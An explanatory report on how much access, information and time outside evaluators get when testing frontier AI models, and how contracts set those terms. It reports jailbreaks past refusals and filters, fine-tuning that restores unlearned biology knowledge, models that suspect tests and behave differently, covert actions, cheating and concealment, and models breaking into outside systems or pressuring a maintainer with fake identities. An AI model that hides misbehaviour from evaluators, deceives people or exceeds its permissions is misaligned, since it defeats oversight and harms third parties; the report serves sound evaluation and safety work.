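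Testing the layers separately also makes rare failures easier to measure. Suppose that jailbreaks get past the model's refusals in 10% of attempts, and that the filter misses 2% of the resulting answers. The whole product then fails in 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.2% of attempts, and a tester would need about 5,000 attempts to see ten failures. With separate access, the tester would see ten failures of each layer after about 100 attempts on the model and 500 harmful answers fed straight to the filter. But multiplying the two rates assumes that the layers fail independently. A prompt that gets past the model's refusals, for instance by putting everything in code, may also get past the filter, so the tester still needs a final run with everything switched on.

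A helpful-only model can supply those harmful answers, but its main use is to rule out refusals as the explanation for a low score. In 2024 AISI called for evaluators to have such a model alongside the version due for release, and to be able to switch off safeguards and fine-tune. CAISI's specialists tested GPT-5.5's hacking skills on launch versions and switched to a version with reduced refusals when they met a refusal. This kept the test close to the real product without letting a refusal end it.

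A model with *reduced* refusals may still refuse sometimes, so the evaluator has to count its refusals. Training a model to stop refusing might also damage its other abilities. The evaluator can check for this by comparing the model's scores before and after that training on harmless tasks of similar difficulty. If the scores match, a helpful-only model's failure at a dangerous task can support the claim that, with this harness and this budget, the model probably can't do the task even for someone who gets around its safeguards. The claim doesn't cover a user who retrains the model, or a model that underperforms on purpose.

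### Reading the reasoning

The leading models write out their reasoning before they answer, but developers often hide the raw text from users. An evaluator who can read it has a better chance of telling why a model failed a task. The model may have misunderstood the task, decided to refuse, or never found the key idea, and these explanations have very different implications for how dangerous it is. The text can also show that the model suspects it is being tested.

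GPT-5.5 passed Apollo's sandbagging tests when judged by its answers alone, scoring 99.6% even on a set where it had an incentive to score below 50%. Evaluators needed its reasoning to see that it suspected an alignment test in 52% of those samples, compared with 0% without the incentive. In some reasoning traces, it explicitly called the exercise a test for sandbagging or deception.

The model did well even in the 48% of samples where it showed little or no sign of suspecting a test. Only 0.4% of all its answers were wrong, so even if every wrong answer came from those samples, it was still right in at least 99.2% of them (1 − 0.004 ÷ 0.48). Suspicion that the model wrote down therefore can't explain its good score. But it might have suspected a test in those samples without writing so, and reading the traces can't rule that out.

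Apollo examined early checkpoints of Claude Opus 4.6 in January 2026 and found no flagrant misbehaviour in preliminary testing, but the model's output very often included remarks about being tested. Apollo therefore concluded that it could not learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments, according to a passage from Anthropic's system card quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*. An evaluator without access to the reasoning traces might have reported the lack of flagrant misbehaviour as good news.

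Evaluators who can edit a model's reasoning, as well as read it, can test whether the model behaves differently when it suspects it is being tested. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes such an experiment on OpenAI's o3, from a joint project with OpenAI. Removing the reasoning about being tested raised the rate of covert actions, such as concealing information from the user, from 13.2% to 24.2%. In another comparison, inserting such reasoning lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%. Because the researchers changed the reasoning themselves, these results are much better evidence than a correlation that suspicion affects behaviour. They suggest that a test of a suspicious model can understate misbehaviour by almost half. The experiment measured behaviour, not ability, so it doesn't show that suspicious models also hide their skills.

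The best-known evaluators can now get raw reasoning fairly easily. OpenAI has shared it with METR and Apollo since GPT-5. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI provided it from their most capable internal models for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). But visible reasoning is becoming less informative, and OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) predicts that this trend will continue as models become more intelligent.

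### When the dangerous answer is rare

Language models normally pick each word partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a thousand refusals and then a harmful answer. Suppose the chance of a harmful answer is p = 1 in 10,000. An evaluator who takes n independent samples will miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which is about 90% for 1,000 samples. To have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, the evaluator needs about 30,000 samples, and estimating its rate to within 20% of the true value takes close to a million. If a million users each send that prompt once, about 100 will get the harmful answer.

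Output probabilities offer a shortcut. Before choosing each token, the model assigns a probability to every candidate. An evaluator who can see these numbers for a string of their own choosing can multiply them:

P(string) = P(token 1) × P(token 2, given token 1) × P(token 3, given tokens 1 and 2) × …

All the probabilities also depend on the prompt. If the harmful answer is ten tokens long and the model gives each token a probability of 0.4, the whole answer has a probability of 0.4¹⁰, or about 1 in 9,500. The evaluator can calculate this from a single pass through the model, without waiting for it to produce the answer by chance. In practice, programmers add the logarithms of the probabilities instead of multiplying the probabilities themselves, which is why developers offer "log-probabilities".

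The calculation covers only that exact string. If the model could word the same answer in 500 ways, each with a chance of 1 in 10,000, the total chance of the harmful answer would be 5%. An evaluator who checked only one wording would underestimate that chance by a factor of 500. The method doesn't work for long answers. If every token has a probability of 0.9, an exact answer of 200 tokens has a chance of less than one in a billion, even if the model nearly always gives that answer in some form. Output probabilities therefore suit short answers, such as a password or a choice between options. They can establish a minimum for the danger but can't show that it is small. Sampling is slower, but it catches any wording that the grader recognises.

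When a model reasons before it answers, the probability of an answer depends on that reasoning. The evaluator therefore has to sample many reasoning traces, calculate the answer's probability after each one and average the results.

For multiple-choice tests, output probabilities mainly save effort. If a model that answers directly gives the correct option a probability of 70%, ten samples estimate that figure with a standard error of about 14 percentage points, while the probabilities give it exactly. Charnock and colleagues note that evaluators therefore need fewer samples for a reliable result, which helps when time is short. They class this access as grey-box because it gives a limited view of the model's internals, and warn that a tester could use the probabilities to infer details of the model's architecture.

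### Retraining the model

To fine-tune a closed model, an evaluator sends training examples to the developer's servers, which adjust the model and let the evaluator query the result. Fine-tuning helps evaluators avoid mistaking a suppressed ability for an absent one. Developers sometimes try to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, which is called unlearning, and the model may then fail a test however the evaluator words the questions.

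The most direct evidence that depth of access changes results comes from *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* by Che, Casper and colleagues (2025). They used eight methods to make a small open model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, unlearn dual-use biology, and saved eight versions of the model over the course of each. Adding one public model gave them 65 models. They then tried to bring the knowledge back with 11 attacks. Five searched for prompts that would work on any question, and six tampered with the model by fine-tuning it, deleting some of its connections or changing its internal numbers as it ran.

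The original model answered 70% of the biology questions correctly, where guessing would score about 25%. The most successful unlearning method cut this to 26% while leaving the model's other abilities mostly intact. The best prompt attack raised the score only to 28%, so an evaluator with black-box access would have concluded that the knowledge was gone. The best tampering attack raised it to 66%. Only one method resisted tampering, with a score of 36% after the best attack, but it left the model barely able to write fluently.

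Fine-tuning did this with at most 128 examples and 16 training steps per attack. For six of the eight methods, a single step on 64 examples raised the score by more than 25 points. The examples in the strongest attacks were biology papers, so the evaluator may be *teaching* the model the dangerous material instead of uncovering it, though one training step can hardly teach a model that much biology. This concern is more serious with longer training. A sensible check is to fine-tune on unrelated text as well, which Che and colleagues did with Wikipedia articles.

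The researchers also tested whether tampering with a model can show evaluators what prompts not yet invented might achieve. The better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best of five prompt attacks on 64 of the 65 models. Researchers affiliated with AISI then tried a prompt attack they had kept secret from the rest of the team, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65. Fine-tuning therefore gives a fairly cautious estimate of what new prompts might achieve, though the estimate would have been too low for five models.

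The agreement in 64 out of 65 is weaker evidence than it sounds, because most of the models were versions of one another and all came from one model that is small by 2026 standards. The questions also tested knowledge, not the long chains of action that matter in hacking. On the original model, which had unlearned nothing, the best prompt attack did slightly better than the best tampering attack (75% against 71%). Fine-tuning seems most valuable when a developer claims to have removed something from a model.

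Evaluators need to be able to fine-tune a model that anyone can download, since attackers will be able to fine-tune it too. Che and colleagues note that Meta doesn't mention tampering attacks in its published accounts of testing Llama 2 and Llama 3 before release.

### Looking at activations and gradients

Activations are the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. Gradients measure how a small change in one of the model's numbers would change its output. An evaluator who has both can search for failures much more efficiently. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible strings of 20 tokens, and an evaluator who sees only outputs has to guess which ones to try. Gradients indicate which changes to a prompt are most likely to make the model fail.

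Casper and colleagues report that gradient-based attacks dominate in research on image models. Text is harder to attack with gradients because words can't be changed by tiny amounts, and some black-box attacks on language models work about as well. But gradients can produce strings that look like gibberish and that no human tester would think of. Researchers developed several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by using the internals of open models to build such strings, then finding that they also worked on the closed models. Outsiders can therefore get part of the benefit of white-box access without the developer's help.

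Che and colleagues used the results of other attacks to predict how well the most successful prompt attack on each model would work. Using tampering attacks as well as prompt attacks raised the correlation between predicted and actual success from 0.77 to 0.83. For a developer concerned only about prompts, that is a real but modest improvement.

Activations can also show information that a model represents internally but doesn't put into words. Evaluators often look for it with a probe, a simple classifier trained to recognise a concept in the activations. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might pander to its users' politics. If a probe can't distinguish conservative from liberal users by the model's activations, the model probably can't tailor its answers to their politics, although the probe may have missed the information. Black-box tests can only collect examples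 in which the model did or didn't pander.

Anthropic examined Claude Mythos Preview with probes and a tool that turns activations into words. According to Apollo Research, in 0.8% of cases the model wrote that it might be in a test, and in 6.5% its activations showed signs of awareness that it had not written down. A later Anthropic method found such signs in 16% of cases where the model had not written that it might be in a test. The figures based on activations depend heavily on how often the tools raise false alarms. If a tool wrongly flagged 5% of unsuspecting cases and caught every real one, a measured rate of 6.5% would mean a true rate of about 1.6%.

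Changing the activations avoids some of this uncertainty. When Anthropic suppressed the internal patterns it associated with being tested in Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, some kinds of misbehaviour became more common. The method is similar to editing o3's reasoning, but it also works when the model writes no reasoning down. It is probably the best available way to address the doubt left by GPT-5.5's sandbagging results, but the evaluator needs the developer's permission to alter the model as it runs.

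### How much access should outsiders get?

Apollo argued in May 2026 that evaluators should now assume models always recognise a test, and that this affects every black-box result. It wants outside evaluators to have access to at least raw reasoning, activations, fine-tuning, versions with fewer safeguards and the relevant tools. It also says that a developer that suppresses test awareness in its own evaluations should let outsiders do the same. More generally, Apollo proposes that outsiders get every kind of access the developer's own evaluators used, unless the developer can show that the outsiders don't need it.

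METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour fairly openly. This reassured METR because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR gave OpenAI credit for not training the model to make its reasoning look better. If a later model seems to behave better, the improvement might be real, or the model might be better at hiding misbehaviour. METR thinks that the usual tests before release can't determine which, because that would take deep access to the developer's internal systems.

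Developers tend to argue that access should fit the purpose of the test. OpenAI's playbook for outside evaluators matches each set-up to a claim and offers reasoning traces where evaluators need them to assess deception, sandbagging or awareness of the test. It doesn't oppose white-box access. It was possible to see that the Astra models had broken into Zero Energy without looking at their activations. Deeper access also takes up the developer's staff time and makes theft or leaks more likely. Google went further in 2021 and told the European Union that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to its source code. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated.

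Evaluators who have more access than a likely attacker can also measure the wrong risk. One of the unlearned models in the study by Che and colleagues scored 38% under the best prompt attack and 71% under the best tampering attack. If a company sells only a chat service, keeps its weights secure and doesn't let customers fine-tune, 38% is closer to what a malicious customer could get, while 71% describes what someone who stole the weights could get.

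Apollo Research's case for deeper access is strongest for tests of whether a model is deceiving its evaluators and weaker for ordinary tests of dangerous skills. Apollo specialises in testing for deception, so it would benefit from the access it recommends. It has conceded that, since nobody has yet seen a scheming model in the wild, it isn't clear how to test for one correctly "even with perfect access". Apollo says developers have little reason to open their training to outsiders who lack a mature method, but outsiders can't develop that method without access. It proposes deepening access gradually.

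The two sides agree that the claim should determine the access, but disagree about who decides what access a claim needs. Apollo's parity rule would make the developer justify each refusal of access. That seems reasonable where a developer relies on white-box results to call its model safe, since outsiders otherwise have to take those results on trust. Parity doesn't help, though, if the developer never looks inside the model either. In practice developers still decide, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes outsiders' grey-box and white-box access as highly limited, so few outside evaluators can make the claims in the last four rows of this table.

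| Claim | Least access that supports it | Main remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| A customer can get this harmful help | Released product | The developer may since have changed the product |
| The model can do this before its launch | Pre-release version, with safeguards off if they interfere | The launched version may differ |
| The filter, and not the model, stops this attack | Filters that the tester can switch off | Another attack may defeat both layers |
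| Someone who gets past the safeguards will probably fail at this task | Helpful-only model | A better harness, a bigger budget or hidden ability |
| The model did not say that it suspected a test | Raw reasoning traces | It may have suspected one without writing so |
| This exact short answer has a 1 in 10,000 chance | Output probabilities | Other wordings add to the danger |
| Someone who retrains the model can't cheaply restore a removed ability | Fine-tuning without filters on the examples | Better training data or longer training |
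| The model shows no internal sign of suspecting a test | Activations | The probe may have missed it |
| The model would behave the same if it didn't suspect a test | Activations that the tester can change | The change may have other effects on the model |

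## What information and how much time do evaluators need?

An evaluator with full access to a model's internals still doesn't know what data the model was trained on, which tools customers will give it, or the results of the developer's own tests. Nobody can work out most of this from the model alone, especially in the few days outside evaluators usually get. Charnock and colleagues therefore treat information and time as separate parts of access. They divide the information into four kinds: training data, deployment settings, internal test results and safeguards. A developer can disclose each in outline or in detail.

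### What each kind of information prevents, and what it costs

Knowing about the **training data** helps an evaluator tell skill from memory. GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, but OpenAI believes that the model's memory of known flaws may have inflated it. In one task, OpenAI gave Astra a description of a flaw catalogued in 2023 and the patch for it. Astra failed to build a working attack, then recalled a different flaw, catalogued in 2024, and broke in through that one. To test a model only on flaws it can't have seen, as OpenAI did in its second test, an outside evaluator needs at least the date on which the training data ended. Full disclosure is commercially risky, because a competitor could copy the way a developer selects and filters its data.

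**Deployment settings** include a model's tools, permissions and system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a user's request. With standard settings, Astra completed 2.4% of requests to build a proof-of-concept exploit, a working demonstration of an attack. With Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's programme for vetted defenders, it completed 92%. An evaluator who knew only about the standard settings might conclude that no customer can get working exploits from the model. Disclosing the settings could let attackers search the exact configuration for weaknesses, or let rivals copy the harness.

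**Internal test results** are easy to misread without the scoring method. Astra scored 63.33% on 60 questions about hands-on biology, below the expert baseline of 80%. When OpenAI counted refusals and incomplete "safe" answers as correct, the score rose to 90%. The model therefore appears to have answered 38 questions correctly, avoided 16 and got six wrong. SecureBio leaves refused questions out of its scores, which would give 38 out of 44, or about 86%. An outsider who received only the first score would wrongly place the model below the expert baseline.

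Transcripts can expose faults that wouldn't appear in any summary. In another OpenAI test, the model had to pick out the proteins that would bind to a target, and wasn't told that only one of the five candidates would. The transcripts showed that some intermediate versions of the model worked this out from a label in the test software containing the phrase "single_true". But transcripts can be dangerous to share, because those from hacking tests may contain working attacks on software flaws that haven't been fixed. OpenAI withholds even the names of some products that Astra broke into.

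A developer can instead give yes-or-no assurances. According to Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI once confirmed to METR that its internal results did not contradict METR's findings. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) credits OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" with raising METR's confidence in its GPT-5 results. Such answers take little effort and reveal little, but the evaluator has to trust the developer's honesty and the quality of its tests. Actual scores give the evaluator more information, and they helped METR judge GPT-5.6 Sol after cheating had spoiled METR's own estimate.

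Details of the **safeguards** help an evaluator understand why a product refused a request. OpenAI makes the model refuse a broader range of hacking requests from accounts that it considers high-risk. A tester who spends days sending such requests from an ordinary account may well be treated as high-risk, and would then overestimate how often the product refuses a first-time attacker. But an attacker who learned the threshold for high-risk accounts could stay just below it. OpenAI sometimes shares sensitive details only with selected outside reviewers, as it has done with its detailed biological attack scenarios.

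### How long evaluators have had

The blogger miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* lists published testing periods up to April 2026, collected with help from an AI model and spot-checked. Every row of this table except the last comes from that list.

| Model and release | Outside evaluator | Time before release |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
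| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | About a week |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | AISI and Apollo Research | Less than a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days |
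| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | AISI | None |

The last entry comes from ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, which cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic let comparable American organisations test the model. The table leaves out the many tests whose length nobody published, so it may not be representative. The longest continuous access one developer gave any outside evaluator lasted between two and three weeks, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025).

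Evaluators sometimes had more time in the past. Individual experts who probed GPT-4o in 2024 seem to have had about ten weeks with successive versions before its launch. By July 2026, some testers said they got days instead of weeks, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). Researchers also often had to share a single connection to the model, with a cap on usage.

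When time is short, evaluators may give no formal assessment or leave tests unfinished. Apollo Research received its first version of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026, 12 days before the launch, and a second on 26 January. It expected the experiments it needed to take a long time to develop, and declined to give a formal assessment. OpenAI says that AISI had limited time for one set of tests on GPT-6 Astra, but not how many days. AISI could not finish the part in which the model works as an agent.

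### What fits into a week, and what doesn't

In a week, an evaluator whose tests are already built can run them, try known jailbreaks and find obvious weaknesses. Charnock and colleagues think that evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't design new tests, adapt old ones, build a harness for the model or repeat failed runs. This seems right for most work on agents, since METR takes one to two weeks just to review suspicious runs.

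**Repeating runs** can take weeks. Suppose a model succeeds about 30% of the time at an attack that takes 15 hours. To estimate that rate to within 10 percentage points (at 95% confidence), an evaluator needs about 81 runs. These take between five and six days with ten runs going at once, or about seven weeks one at a time. A usage cap can therefore limit testing as much as a short testing period can.

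**Repairing a faulty test** takes time mainly because someone has to notice the fault first. OpenAI published Astra's scores on the medical test HealthBench on 3 September and corrected them on 22 September, after finding that it had misconfigured the test. In a hacking exercise, Astra took 29 hours to break into a web browser. Experts then realised that this copy of the browser lacked some of the usual protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to break into the official version, so a tester with one day of access would have seen neither success.

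**Building new tasks** can easily take months, as it did for Zero Energy, and may also be expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client wanted a harder hacking test based on serious, unpublished flaws. He said EquiStamp would have to buy these flaws on the market for $50,000 to $100,000 each, competing with the Russian and North Korean governments. For a test with 20 flaws, the flaws alone would cost $1–2 million.

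The European Union's code of practice for AI developers calls 20 business days appropriate for most tests. That is enough time to adapt existing tasks, fix the faults and repeat the runs, but evaluators need to build simulated networks beforehand. A trial with people also takes longer than 20 business days. Participants in the biology trial by Hong and colleagues spent eight weeks in the laboratory, after the researchers had recruited and trained them. A developer that wants a human trial before release therefore has to start it on an earlier version of the model.

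### When the model changes after the test

During a longer testing period, the developer may keep changing the model. Evaluators who start a month before release may therefore test something noticeably different from what customers get, but waiting for the final version leaves them almost no time.

A model's abilities can change a lot between versions. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that the newer version of Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete AISI's Cooling Tower simulation, only about a month after the model's first launch. Both versions had the same name, so a reader of the earlier test report could easily have applied its findings to the newer version.

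A developer may also release a variant that has no published tests. OpenAI launched GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Pro on the same day in March 2026, but published a system card only for Thinking. The forum post *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* argues that Pro was probably the more dangerous model. Its authors knew of no safety tests on Pro, though OpenAI may have run some without publishing them.

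Evaluators should do the slow work on an early version of the model, then repeat a fixed selection of tests on the final one. The developer should also tell them what it changed in between. For example, more training on computer code would be a reason to repeat the hacking tests first.

Apollo Research objects to the focus on release. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during OpenAI's own safety testing. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that no test of a finished model could have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. The objection is strong for models that might act without authorisation, but weaker for misuse by customers, who can't misuse a model before they have it.

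### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues combine model access, information and time into three levels. Each level includes everything in the one before it.

| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Queries before release, versions from during training, a helpful-only version, reasoning traces, filters that testers can switch off | Unfiltered fine-tuning, control over how the model picks words, output probabilities, the filters' responses | Full access to activations, gradients and filters, and fine-tuning towards a goal that the tester defines |
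| Training data | Topics left out, dual-use topics included, subjects of fine-tuning and safety training | Nothing | Detailed contents and selection methods |
| Deployment settings | System prompt, tools and permissions | Connections to tools and data, settings used when the model runs | Design of the harness |
| Internal tests | Statements about the results, including conflicting ones | Detailed methods | Full reports and transcripts |
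| Safeguards | List, design and measured performance | Nothing | Thresholds, safety training data, rules for staff access |
| Time | At least 20 business days | The same | More than 20 business days |

They suggest AL1 for minor updates and models that pose little risk, AL2 for significant jumps in ability, and AL3 for still larger jumps or when the release decision depends on the results. They consider AL2 "clearly within reach" for the leading developers, because contracts and controlled interfaces can contain most of the added risk.

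Developers have already provided many parts of AL2, including fine-tuning, output probabilities and the responses of safety filters. These examples show that each part is feasible, but they come from separate arrangements, and several date from 2022 and 2023. In none of them did one evaluator get all of AL2 for a new leading model.

Current practice is furthest from meeting the time requirements. Even AL1 requires 20 business days, and of the tests in the table of testing periods, only METR's work on GPT-5 might qualify. METR got its first version on 10 July 2025, 20 business days before the release on 7 August, but its evaluation lasted three weeks and it isn't clear whether it still had access up to the release. AL2 may be technically feasible, but based on the published figures, most developers haven't yet met AL1.

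The paper is also inconsistent about time. It describes AL1 as giving evaluators "minimal time", too little to repeat tests or design their own, but its list of what AL1 includes requires the same 20 days as AL2. The label "minimal information" doesn't fit AL1 well either, because AL1 includes information about the design and performance of the safeguards, which the paper elsewhere classes as substantial disclosure. If an evaluator reported only "AL1", readers would be unsure what access the evaluator had.

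The paper bases its levels on public information, so actual access may be better than it assumes. It also matches the levels to three standards in the European code: "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" methods. This match is the paper's own interpretation, and others may read the code differently, so a developer can't assume that providing AL1 satisfies the regulator.

### What can make up for what

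More of one kind of access can sometimes compensate for less of another. Charnock and colleagues suggest that a developer that can give evaluators little time could offer output probabilities, so that they need fewer samples to get precise results, or more information, so that they can interpret their results faster. A developer worried about trade secrets could allow deeper access to the model and disclose less about how it was made.

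More information or staff can make up for limited time only in some tests. Output probabilities save time on multiple-choice questions, but they don't shorten a 15-hour attack on a network. A good guide to the harness might save days on that attack, and METR received such a guide from OpenAI for GPT-5.6 Sol. More staff can get through transcripts faster, but they can't shorten an eight-week laboratory trial. An evaluator who has only three days can make little use of hundreds of pages of internal reports.

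Some gaps can't be filled from other sources. A backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave, is very hard to find from outputs alone, even for an evaluator who has all the training data. A long stay doesn't make up for restricted access either. In November 2026, OpenAI agreed to let six people from Apollo Research work inside the company for four months (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). That is far more than 20 business days, so the pilot reaches AL3 if judged by time alone. But Apollo now says that OpenAI has narrowed the pilot and that it may be unable to reach a finding (EconoTimes, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, 2026).

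### A minor update

AL1 requires too much testing time for a minor update, since a developer that released an update every month would have outsiders testing almost continuously. But it may also require too little scrutiny of the claim that an update is minor. The newer version of Mythos Preview shows that nobody should take a developer's word for this.

A quick screen before choosing the level would deal with both problems. The evaluator repeats a fixed set of tests on the new version and asks for the full period only if the scores rise clearly. Ten attempts are too few for this, because an evaluator needs about 40 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 30% to 60%. If they already have 40 runs of the old version and can do ten at a time, 40 new runs of a 15-hour attack take two and a half days. The evaluator also needs a list of what the developer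 changed, a version with the safeguards off and the same harness as before. The screen would miss smaller rises, so the evaluator should compare each update with the last version that had a full test, not just the previous update.

### A large jump in hacking ability

GPT-6 Astra would warrant AL3 under the paper's criteria, because it was a very large jump and OpenAI's release decisions depended on how well it could hack. Its outside testers got parts of AL1 and AL2. OpenAI gave SecureBio a helpful-only version for its biology tests, and let four private firms that attacked the safeguards see which layer had blocked each attempt.

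Gradients add little to a hacking test when the tester can see whether the attack worked, although access to activations would help if the model did suspiciously badly. The tester would benefit more from a model with its safeguards off, the training data's cutoff date, the developer's best harness and the transcripts of its internal hacking tests. This is roughly AL1 access to the model with AL3 information about internal tests, rather than the full AL3 bundle. Charnock and colleagues allow such mixtures and describe their taxonomy as a menu.

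The evaluators would most need time and the capacity to do runs in parallel. GPT-6 Astra's median run on Zero Energy lasted 42.6 hours, so 11 runs of that length would take almost 20 days one after another but less than two days in parallel. With enough capacity, four weeks would have been long enough to find the misconfigured router, correct the network and run the whole test again.

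## How do developers and evaluators agree the terms of access?

Unless a law requires otherwise, an evaluator gets four weeks with a model, or a version without safeguards, only if the developer agrees. The two sides usually settle the terms in a private contract. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Miles Brundage and colleagues, January 2026) describes these contracts as one-offs whose terms the public rarely sees, and says developers can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of an assessment. Many of the publicly known terms come from METR's reports, which include notes on independence and redaction. METR is well known and well funded, so other evaluators may be getting worse terms.

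### From first contact to publication

Either side can approach the other first. An Anthropic employee, for example, started the project in which a METR researcher spent three weeks attacking the company's systems for monitoring its own AI agents.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to be publicly accountable for its decisions, but that publishing some of the relevant information would help malicious users or competitors. An outside evaluator can examine that information and publish a reasoned conclusion. A developer presumably also wants to release its model on schedule and to hear about any problem before the public does. The Frontier Model Forum endorses outside assessments "where appropriate", which leaves its members free to decline one.

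The evaluator wants enough access to reach a conclusion, the right to publish it, and an invitation to test the next model. Pushing for more access or for the right to publish can make the developer less likely to invite the evaluator back.

METR's exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March 2026 shows the usual stages. Each company supplied its most capable internal models and a range of non-public information. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which of its secrets METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report and sent the companies a draft a week before publication to notify them, not to seek their approval. It made minor edits in response to their comments. Until a company had approved its disclosures, it could withdraw without the public finding out.

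### The terms, one by one

The contract should specify the model version, which safeguards the evaluator can switch off, and what happens if the developer changes the model during the evaluation. Some assessments depend more on information from the developer than on access to the model. Before the release of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) received Anthropic's scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. It also had ten business days to query the model and read its reasoning, but used its own tests only to complement Anthropic's information. In such assessments, the developer's promise to answer completely and truthfully matters more than a few extra days with the model.

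Usage limits restrict how precise a result can be. Estimating a 30% success rate to within 10 percentage points takes 81 runs. At the median token use and cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs on Zero Energy, those runs would use 5.9 billion tokens and cost about $13,600. Under a cap of one billion tokens, the evaluator could finish only 13 runs, and the margin would grow to about 25 points.

Developers often cover the computing costs. METR accepts significant quantities of free tokens from developers but has never accepted money from them. The tokens cost a developer much less than their list price, but an evaluator that relies on them would struggle if the developer stopped providing them.

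Confidentiality terms limit who on the evaluator's side may know about the work. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of sensitivity. Only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. This makes leaks less likely, but it also means fewer colleagues can check the analysis.

The evaluator also has secrets to protect, including its test questions. When a test runs on the developer's servers, the developer's staff may be able to read the questions in the logs, and a later model could learn the answers in training. The contract can bar the developer from training on the logs and allow only its security staff to read them. Evaluators withhold some material from the public as well. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends as much transparency as possible, so that others can judge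 a test and repeat it where feasible. According to AISI's summary, the paper makes exceptions for chemical, biological, nuclear and hacking test sets and for details of jailbreaks.

Payment gives the developer leverage, since an evaluator may hesitate to offend a paying client. METR worked on Mythos 5.1 without pay. It relies mostly on donations, including some from AISI, and refuses them from employees of leading AI companies. Under Anthropic's criteria, evaluators should hold no shares in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally.

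Some developers see a report before publication only as a courtesy, while others can veto it. Earlier agreements required METR to submit some reports to companies for approval. For Mythos 5.1, METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. A factual check by the company is useful because an outsider can easily misunderstand its internal systems. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends giving companies a structured chance to correct errors without letting them influence the conclusions.

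Redaction lets a developer remove secrets without blocking a whole report, but the evaluator needs the right to disclose that material was removed. In the spring exercise, METR mentioned redactions only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. Some details that supported METR's main claims were removed without any note in the text.

In October 2026, Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. The journalist 春夏冬 (2026) reported in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that its six members received company hardware, desks and nearly the same permissions as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto the publication of the team's risk analysis.

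| METR's work in 2026 | What METR could use | What the developer controlled |
|---|---|---|
| Risk report on four companies, February–March | Internal models, raw reasoning, non-public information | Redaction of its own information, and silent withdrawal |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September | Benchmark scores, a questionnaire, an interview and ten business days of queries | Review and editing, with METR's sign-off |
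| Pace of Anthropic's research, August–October | Internal data and about 15 interviews | Redaction of any non-public information, which METR could disclose |
| Employee-like access, from October | Internal tools and systems | No veto over the risk analysis |

Liability terms have to cover both leaks and damage from the test itself. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), for example, links to a report on an AISI test in which Claude Mythos 5 used fake identities to press a real software maintainer to approve malicious code. AISI says its investigations have found no evidence of real-world harm. If there had been harm, the maintainer might have had a claim against the tester, the developer or both. A contract between the tester and developer can divide the cost, but it can't remove the maintainer's right to sue. Unlimited liability for a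 leak would exclude most nonprofits from testing, because few could cover the loss if a leading model were stolen.

Finally, the contract should say whom the evaluator must tell if it finds a dangerous ability, how quickly, and whether it may warn a government. It can also require the developer to delay the release, or at least to respond in writing, and to let the evaluator test any fix. In a three-week exercise, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, found weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected its working systems, but METR has not verified this.

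### A floor for the terms

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that test AI, drew up a standard called AEF-1 that sets minimum conditions for access, independence and transparency. It covers the relationship between the tester and the company, whereas the NAAIMES guidance and OpenAI's playbook deal mainly with how to run a test.

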